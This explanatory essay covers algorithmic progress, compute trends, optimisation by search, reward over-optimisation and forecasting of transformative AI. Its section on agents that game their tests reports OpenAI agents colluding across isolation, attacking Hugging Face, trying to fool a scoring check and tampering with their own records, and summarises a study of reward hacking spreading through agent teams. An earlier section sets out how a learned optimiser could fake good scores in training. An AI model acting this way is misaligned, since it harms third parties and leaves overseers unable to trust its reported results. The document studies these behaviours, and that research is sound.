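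Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from higher spending. Among the best-value models, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed. For the mathematics and software benchmarks, the same adjustment lowers the trend by only 15 to 20 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions, improved those two skills without making each answer much more expensive.

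The rising cost of running AI on a task doesn't necessarily delay automation, because the tasks are also getting longer. Redwood Research compared the AI's cost with a human's for tasks of the length that each leading model completes half the time. The ratio of AI cost to human cost has not risen from one leading model to the next. Even when AI spending was limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that AI could manage still doubled about every three months.

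The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability has also fallen. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among large developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. At the frontier, by contrast, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold in their data, and they attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to it. That growth is exaggerated, because their best early model is Meta's Llama 70B and GPT-4 already existed by then.

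### Training compute for a fixed ability

For years the standard estimate of how fast the compute needed for training falls came from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who collected results from hundreds of language models released since 2012. They fitted an equation in which performance depends on a model's size and its amount of training data, and a given amount of either becomes more effective each year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold drop each year and a 22,000-fold drop over the whole period.

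Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also by Ho, gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year on updated data. The method wrongly assumes that every laboratory is equally efficient at any given time. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of small models got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could make the estimated growth rate several times too high.

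Long trends are hard to measure because models soon reach the top of any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

**score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))**

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. After fitting this to 1,324 scores, they related capability to training compute *F*:

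***C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b***

The slope *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Each generation of Meta's Llama models includes several sizes trained in the same way, so differences within a generation give *k*, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

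This result depends heavily on *k*. If extra compute helps little, most of the progress must have come from better methods. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold one. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a higher figure. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach that score, and fitted a line through the successive records. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models suggest a similar rate of about 40-fold a year, since the later one, which came seven and a half months after the earlier one, did better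 with a tenth of the compute.

A single model can badly distort such lines. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first in the data to reach a score of 45, using an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less, although AI training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. The slopes for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, but leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama model lowers the weighted average only to 44-fold. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained them for these tests, and reasoning models make up for less training with more inference. Taking other research into account, Scher's own guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

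### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates rest on the assumption that an improvement in methods is equally useful at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by looking for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They undid one improvement at a time in a small Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

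The tested changes included the switch to Transformers from the older LSTM design, which reads text one token at a time. Together, these changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Including published estimates for better data and other improvements that were not part of these tests brought the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

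They found much of the rest by training models of several sizes. Let *f*(*C*) be the gain from a new method at compute *C*, so that the new method with *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) FLOP does as well as the old one with *C*. For most improvements, *f* was about the same at every size they tried. For the switch to Transformers, *f* rose from 7.9 at a high error level to 29 at a lower error level, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives an *f* of about 350.

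The other improvement that grows with scale is a better balance between model size and training data. Developers had followed a rule that made large models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper proposed a correction in 2022, which gave another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. All other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. The combined gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

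Measured progress can therefore continue without any new ideas. If developers used the same kind of Transformer every year but trained it with ever more compute, their efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63 per cent a year, because the advantage of Transformers grows with scale. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer wouldn't rise at all. This part of algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

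The evidence for such large gains at scale is thin. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the projection extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute used in those experiments. Few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so a well-tuned one might do better than the projection suggests. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. But if two changes save far more compute at large scale, as the study projects, that would explain how the field could become thousands of times more efficient even though all the tested changes together make a small model less than ten times as efficient.

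### Better data

Another explanation, which doesn't require new model designs, is better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the improvement came from replacing raw web pages with carefully filtered text and text written by other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a version of this claim. They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Moving from the oldest data to the newest reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while moving from the oldest recipe to the newest reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

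Together, the two changes cut the compute needed by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, far less than 12 × 3.7 (about 44). Patel and Han tested only public data and easy multiple-choice questions. Many of the recipe changes exist to keep very large training runs stable, which brings no benefit in a tiny run. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large models can learn from mediocre text too. In that case, the benefit of better data would shrink with scale while the benefit of Transformers grows.

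Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can save even more. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT language model with about 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute Google had already used to train BERT.

### Why the rates run from 3 to 60

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts algorithmic progress at 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold. Much of the spread is due to the estimates measuring different things.

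| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Known improvements, projected to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, many benchmarks | 6-fold |
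| Scher | Least compute to reach a known score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | 3-fold |

Scher's rates are high mainly because he measured how fast other developers catch up with a score that someone has already reached. Those developers can distil the leading model, copy published methods and train for the same tests. A developer trying to set a new record has none of these advantages. Most of the lower estimates also leave out gains made after the initial training on text. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning training improved scores on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have.

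The choice of score also affects how much better methods seem to contribute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early models can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so better methods seem to add little. With a hard score, the old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the gain seems to come from better methods.

Ho's own best guess for all stages of training is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the leading developers' effective compute would grow about 50-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and cheaper chips would account for only a tenth of the growth.

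### What small developers gain

If efficiency gains depend on scale, a small developer can't assume it will match the leaders' yearly rate. With a fixed budget, a group's effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year only if it gets the full threefold gain from better methods. At Patel and Han's rate for small runs, it grows about 2.4-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms brought roughly a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they assume for hardware.

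These experiments are much smaller than anything a serious developer would attempt, though. An H100 at full speed does 10¹⁶ FLOP in ten seconds. At October 2026 rental prices and 40 per cent utilisation, Patel and Han's largest runs would cost about $19 each, and a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the projected gain is 3,360-fold, would cost about $25,000. A start-up with $2 million can train at 10²⁴ FLOP, where it already gets most of the known benefit of Transformers and misses only the improvements that need even larger scales to be useful. Reasoning training may show how such improvements arise. Epoch AI thinks it would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, but became very valuable at the scale of GPT-4. It is not known how many newer methods need more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

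A small developer does much better at reproducing abilities that already exist, because it can use better data and learn from stronger models. This matters if an AI system becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability. Suppose training a model at that level takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and costs $19 million. If the compute needed falls threefold each year and chip rents stay the same, the cost after three years would be about $700,000. It would be less than $5,000 if the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, and less than $100 at 60-fold. Nobody has shown that the two faster rates can last for three years, and they may depend on larger developers continually releasing better models to learn from. But even the slowest rate lowers the cost 27-fold over three years, compared with about 3.3-fold from improvements in chips.

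## How more computation produces stronger optimisers

If the price of computation falls tenfold, a fixed budget pays for a search ten times as large. How much the result improves depends on how the search works. In the simplest method, best-of-*n*, a program draws *n* candidates at random, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. AI developers often use it with language models, which can write a hundred different answers to the same question.

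### Keeping the best of many

If candidate quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 100 candidates is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 better. This advantage grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*), where *n* is the number of candidates. The formula gives values about half a standard deviation too high at these sizes, but it rises at about the right rate.

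Each further tenfold increase therefore adds less. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 1.0 standard deviations, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.6, and going from 100,000 to a million adds 0.5. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, a tenfold price cut takes nearly six years, so someone who already draws 1,000 candidates would wait that long to gain 0.6 standard deviations on the same budget.

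Cheaper computation helps more when a task has a threshold for success. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in 10,000 chance of being correct, and a program can recognise a correct proof. The chance of finding one is about 1 per cent with a hundred attempts, 10 per cent with a thousand and 63 per cent with ten thousand. While the chance of success is low, a tenfold fall in the price of computation raises it almost tenfold for the same budget.

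### Searches that build on earlier tries

Best-of-*n* does not use the candidates it rejects to guide its search. A lock with twenty dials of ten digits has 10²⁰ combinations, so a thief who can only test whole combinations has almost no chance of opening it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 200 tries are enough. Stronger search methods all use a score that rewards partial progress, as the clicks do.

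Evolutionary search keeps the best candidates, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies and repeats. In an idealised case, the copies' scores vary around the previous winner's score as widely as the first candidates' scores varied around the average. Ten rounds of 100 candidates then gain 25 standard deviations, while a single batch of 1,000 gains 3.2. Real searches gain far less, because most changes make a good design worse and improvements become rarer as the design gets better. The method still works well when a computer can test each candidate exactly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. It has found faster ways to multiply certain matrices.

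Reinforcement learning changes the model that generates the candidates. The model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces high-scoring attempts more often. Developers do this computation once, during training, whereas best-of-*n* requires generating *n* attempts for every answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used KL divergence to compare how far best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning move a language model from where it started. KL divergence is zero when the optimised system gives the same answers as the original model with the same probabilities, and grows as those probabilities differ more. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so ten times as many candidates add only about 2.3. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one,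 and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps produced about a hundred times the divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed much more distance from the original model than best-of-*n* did for the same gain, so distance alone doesn't measure improvement. But reinforcement learning can make an answer routine even if the original model writes it less than once in a thousand tries, and best-of-1,000 will rarely find such an answer.

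A model can also search while it answers. In its working notes, a reasoning model checks its steps, abandons an approach that fails and tries another, so its later attempts benefit from its earlier ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens this behaviour by rewarding chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Extra computation helps little, however, if the model can't tell good steps from bad ones.

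### When the score contains errors

The score is usually a proxy for what people want, such as a test suite that stands in for working software, or a model's prediction of which answer a person would prefer. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose the score is the true value plus independent normal noise of equal variance. The best of 1,000 candidates then scores about 4.6, but its true value is only 2.3, half its score. The rest is luck. Gao and colleagues give the general rule, here with both averages set to zero:

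**expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of noise)**

Noise of this kind wastes part of the search but never makes a larger search harmful, whereas a rare, large error can. For example, a score might be exact except for a bug that one candidate in 1,000 happens to trigger. Those candidates get the top mark, whatever their quality.

| Candidates | True value of the winner, exact score | With equal normal noise | With the bug |
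|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The bug hardly matters with 100 candidates, but a search through 10,000 almost certainly finds it, and the winner is then no better than a candidate drawn at random. A buyer who used cheaper computation to search 100 times as many candidates would get the maximum score but lose all the benefit of searching.

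Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. A very high score most likely combines a good deal of true value and noise when both have light tails, but most likely comes from a single enormous error when the noise has much heavier tails. In that case, the expected true value falls back to that of an unselected candidate as the required score rises.

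Developers usually penalise KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty does not guarantee protection when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time but, very rarely, produce an output that mistakenly receives an enormous score. These rare outputs can raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

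But when the researchers sampled tens of thousands of texts for two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for nonsense that one of the models would overrate. Producing the best example they found 1 per cent of the time would have moved a language model more than twice as far from its starting point as best-of-1,000 does, but would barely have raised its average score.

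These were small models, and some of the proofs assume that the error is independent of the true value. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same idea, found that assumption implausible. An expert normally judges a research proposal well, but a proposal written with superhuman skill at manipulation could mislead the expert completely. In that case, the errors get worse as the search gets stronger. The post notes that formal proofs are an exception, because a computer can check them reliably however clever their author is. Abundant computation should therefore be most useful and least risky in fields such as mathematics.

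### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured the damage in language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and used the large one to measure the true gain.

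The true gain rose at first and then fell, even as the imitation's score kept climbing. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-*n*: true gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: true gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes how useful the imitation is at the start, and β how quickly it becomes misleading. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results from searches with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for searches with up to 60,000.

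By that formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, going from the peak to zero takes a lot of computation. If the peak came at 100 candidates, the gain would reach zero at about 5 million. Reinforcement learning covers distance much faster per step, so a developer can overshoot the peak without an enormous amount of computation.

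Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation leads to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model five times as large did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the judge on purpose, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

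*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements used as the true score, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of human judgement. In their mathematical model, the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *K* is the KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons between pairs of answers, and *p* the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. No method of using the comparisons can then do better than:

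**true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))**

More search raises *K*, but once *K* exceeds the second term, only more comparisons can raise the limit. For best-of-*n*, where *K* is close to ln *n*, the number of candidates worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Cheaper computation does not make human judgements cheaper, so a developer who buys only more search will eventually stop gaining.

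Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of ln *M*. For the smallest reward model, plain ln *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain there, but growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted badly. The judge was again an AI model. With a human judge, noise and inconsistency would probably make the limit tighter.

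Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which the same process ends in disaster rather than just a bad answer. Their agent knows its environment and chooses whatever plan scores best on a fixed objective that rates only outcomes. They compare it with an ignorant agent, such as a robot with random, untrained controls, which falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective would instead rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They show that unless someone limits the agent's ability, avoiding catastrophe would require an impractically large amount of information about human preferences in the objective. An agent with the right amount of ability does well, so here too results improve with ability and then get worse.

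The conclusion depends on the conditions, which imply that nearly all the outcomes a powerful optimiser might aim for are about equally bad. That is plausible for a random objective, but less obviously so for one that developers have refined for years. Under these conditions, the objective also stays fixed as the optimiser becomes more capable. In practice, developers correct objectives that produce bad behaviour, so the danger is limited to failures that they don't notice in time or can't reverse.

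### A trillion times more computation

In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what developers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computation. For blind sampling the answer is disappointing. Someone who could afford 1,000 candidates could now afford 10¹⁵, and the best of them would be 8 standard deviations above average instead of 3.2. Kokotajlo's five designs use stronger methods:

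- OmegaStar scales up AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, and uses reinforcement learning to master a vast range of games.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model far larger than GPT-3, combined with an evolutionary search over programs that call it. Each half takes about 10³⁴ FLOP.
- Crystal Nights re-runs evolution in a simulated world until something intelligent appears.
- Skunkworks evolves engineering designs inside simulations, with a million times more computation for the simulations and a million times more for the search.
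- Neuromorph simulates a brain.

A reviewer liked the question but objected that Kokotajlo described the inputs to each design without saying what it would produce. Kokotajlo named no machine that would result from a million times more search in a simulator. The reviewer also worked out a smaller version of Amp that GPT-3's training budget would have covered, with about 1,600 candidates over 1,600 rounds instead of roughly 50,000 over 50,000. Nobody had built it, and nobody could say what 1,600 rounds would fail to produce or what 50,000 would be enough to produce.

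Kokotajlo answered that the missing argument comes from measured trends. AlphaStar was already superhuman at StarCraft, and language models had improved predictably as they grew and gained new abilities, such as learning from a few examples. He had left the argument out partly for lack of space and partly because he didn't want to publish a convincing recipe for dangerous AI.

The reviewer's objection to the essay is right, and the over-optimisation results show that each design needs a score that remains a useful measure under a trillion times more search. In Skunkworks, the search can exploit any error in the simulated physics, so half of the extra computation sensibly goes into accuracy. OmegaStar has exact scores because games provide them, but skill at games may not carry over to anything else. Crystal Nights can reward survival, but most species on Earth have survived without much intelligence,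 so this reward may not produce it.

Training compute for the largest language models grew fivefold a year between 2020 and 2026, which covered about four of the twelve orders of magnitude. Effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, or about seven orders of magnitude in total, but that figure includes the better ideas that Kokotajlo's question rules out. The developers' approach most resembles the first half of Amp, which is a much larger language model.

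### Re-running evolution

*Crystal Nights* relies on an older argument that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, a large enough search can produce it again, and engineers who know what they are looking for should need a smaller search. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that only intelligent beings can ask how hard intelligence was to evolve, and they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Its evolution on Earth therefore doesn't by itself show how large a search is needed.

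*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, compares a case where intelligence evolves on one in 10 Earth-like planets with a case where it evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Observers would see the same thing in both cases, because they can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. In the second case, a faithful re-run of Earth's history would almost certainly stop at bacteria or fish, and a trillion times more computation would make no noticeable difference.

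Other animals provide better evidence. Humans would be here to ask the question even if octopuses weren't clever, so observer selection doesn't guarantee their intelligence. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, and they share an ancestor with humans that was something like a flatworm. Shulman's slides, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list three explanations. Intelligence may evolve easily up to the human level. The last step, from a crow or chimpanzee to a human, may be very hard. Or the common ancestor may already have had an unusually promising nervous system, in which case the lucky step came earlier.

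The second possibility came up in a discussion of Kokotajlo's essay. He suggested that a breeding programme might need fewer than a trillion chimpanzees to produce another species as intelligent as humans. His critic replied that a huge part of the work is already done if the programme starts with an animal as clever as a chimpanzee.

The strength of the evolutionary argument also depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that existing is evidence for theories on which observers are common, which would favour the view that intelligence evolves easily. Others reject that step, and for them the argument must rest on evidence from animals and the timing of events in Earth's history. According to the survey, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". Even then, the argument shows only that some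 search would succeed, not that anyone could afford it. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's law.

### From optimiser to optimising agent

Evolution is also the standard example of a search whose products have goals of their own. It selected genes for leaving copies of themselves, yet it produced humans, who use contraception and plan their lives around friendship, status and music.

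Evan Hubinger and others argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that machine learning could also produce optimisers. Training searches over possible networks and keeps the ones that score well. On a wide range of tasks, a network can't memorise the right action for every situation, and a compact way to do well is to search for a good action as each situation arises. Training could therefore find a network that is itself an optimiser. The network's objective only needs to match the training score in situations that came up during training, and may differ from it elsewhere. In the worst case, the network understands that it is in training and scores well to keep its objective from being changed.

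Cheap computation makes this more likely because developers can afford to train networks on more varied tasks and to give the finished network more steps in which to search. The paper was theoretical, though, and did not show that any existing network worked like this.

On the opposing view, a system can remain a tool however powerful its search is. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared such a system to Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but doesn't try to make the driver take it. AlphaEvolve fits this description fairly well. It tries enormous numbers of programs, and with a hundred times more computation it would find better ones without gaining any reason to acquire money or resist being switched off.

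This is a good reply to the claim that optimisation turns into agency by itself, but a weaker one to the worry that people will build agents deliberately. Customers want the parcel delivered as well as the route planned, so developers train agents to carry out long tasks and reward them for the result. Marklund and colleagues contrast objectives that rate outcomes with objectives that rate actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do. Imitation gives a system much less incentive to find strange plans, but it can't easily teach it to do what no person knows how to do, which is where much of the expected value of advanced AI lies. Cheaper computation makes outcome-based training more affordable.

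### Agents that game their tests

Agents trained in this way now cheat on tests without being told to. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a passing score. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The test's developers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

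*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' motives. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could make impossible tasks look solved, and cared less about stealing answers. The agents' written reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. They joined because it seemed useful to the group's cheating research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

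Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out the answers the test expected. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed a second check would examine how they had obtained them. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, although OpenAI used no such check.

As the theory of optimising agents predicts, the agents sought access and information as means to a higher score, kept at it for days, and tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour. But their goal was close to the one OpenAI had set them, which was to pass the test. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose of the tampering was always to deceive the automated scorer, never a person. This looks more like extreme over-optimisation of a given score than the pursuit of a hidden goal.

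Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gain information for the other agents. This finding doesn't fit either account neatly. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this behaviour.

Most agents never found the others, but a rare discovery by one could spread to hundreds, partly because tens of thousands ran for up to several days. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability could not have reached alone.

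The investigation had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read the records. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. They didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. Before the report appeared, METR had called for investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without such an investigation, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether more training would make the behaviour worse or a better score would remove it.

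Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the episode felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a personal impression, and the report did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which 20,111 agents received programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Of the agents running one of OpenAI's models, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. If 16 such agents worked independently, each with a 7 per cent chance of cheating, there would be a 69 per cent chance that at least one did, and a single accepted example was enough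 to influence the rest. Cheaper computation makes larger teams affordable, which makes a first example more likely.

Yet most of the agents followed the rule until something suggested that cheating was acceptable, whereas a single-minded maximiser of the score would cheat just as readily when alone. Of 68 single agents that read a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that didn't get that sentence and had seen no teammate's work. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Another is that a teammate's code shows them how to cheat. This must be part of it, because 34 per cent of agents still cheated after a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

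The habit only partly carried over. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared. A warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. These figures all come from programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

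Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Weakness is an unlikely explanation, since the model was capable, and Vaid suggests that differences in training may be part of the reason. But an earlier study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so a good result for one of a developer's models on one kind of test may not extend to its other models or to other tests.

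## Forecasting dates from compute trends

Effective compute has grown fairly steadily, so a guess at how much of it human-level AI requires implies a date for its arrival. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which concerns transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, then projected how much the biggest spender could afford in each later year, counting better methods as extra computation. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Because the requirement is very uncertain, Cotra used a wide range of values for it, so the result is a probability for each year.

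### From a brain to a training run

Cotra puts the brain's speed at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's estimate. She multiplies this by ten because human designs may be less efficient than evolution's, which gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second for a model. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. Judging by the neural networks of 2020, a model that uses this much computation would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

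Larger models need more training examples, and Cotra estimated how many from earlier experiments:

**training FLOP = *F* × *H* × 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸**

*F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *P* is the number of parameters, and 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸ is the number of examples. *H* is the effective horizon, the subjective time that has to pass before a developer can tell whether a change made the model better or worse.

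Cotra's example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second (between a bee's brain and a mouse's) and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives 65 billion examples and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million in 2020. At October 2026 rental prices, the same run would cost about $38 million.

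Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, and found anything from one second to several years plausible. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so a developer might need equally long trials to see which of two models learns better. But a developer can shorten the trials by training a model to imitate experts, or by rewarding steps that people already expect to help later. To cover the range, Cotra made three estimates, with typical horizons of half a minute, nine hours and a year.

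### The anchors

Cotra calls these three estimates neural network anchors, and added three others that start from different biological quantities.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (32 years), that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI systems learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person at nearly all language work. She then gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since someone would probably have built the model by then, and this raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

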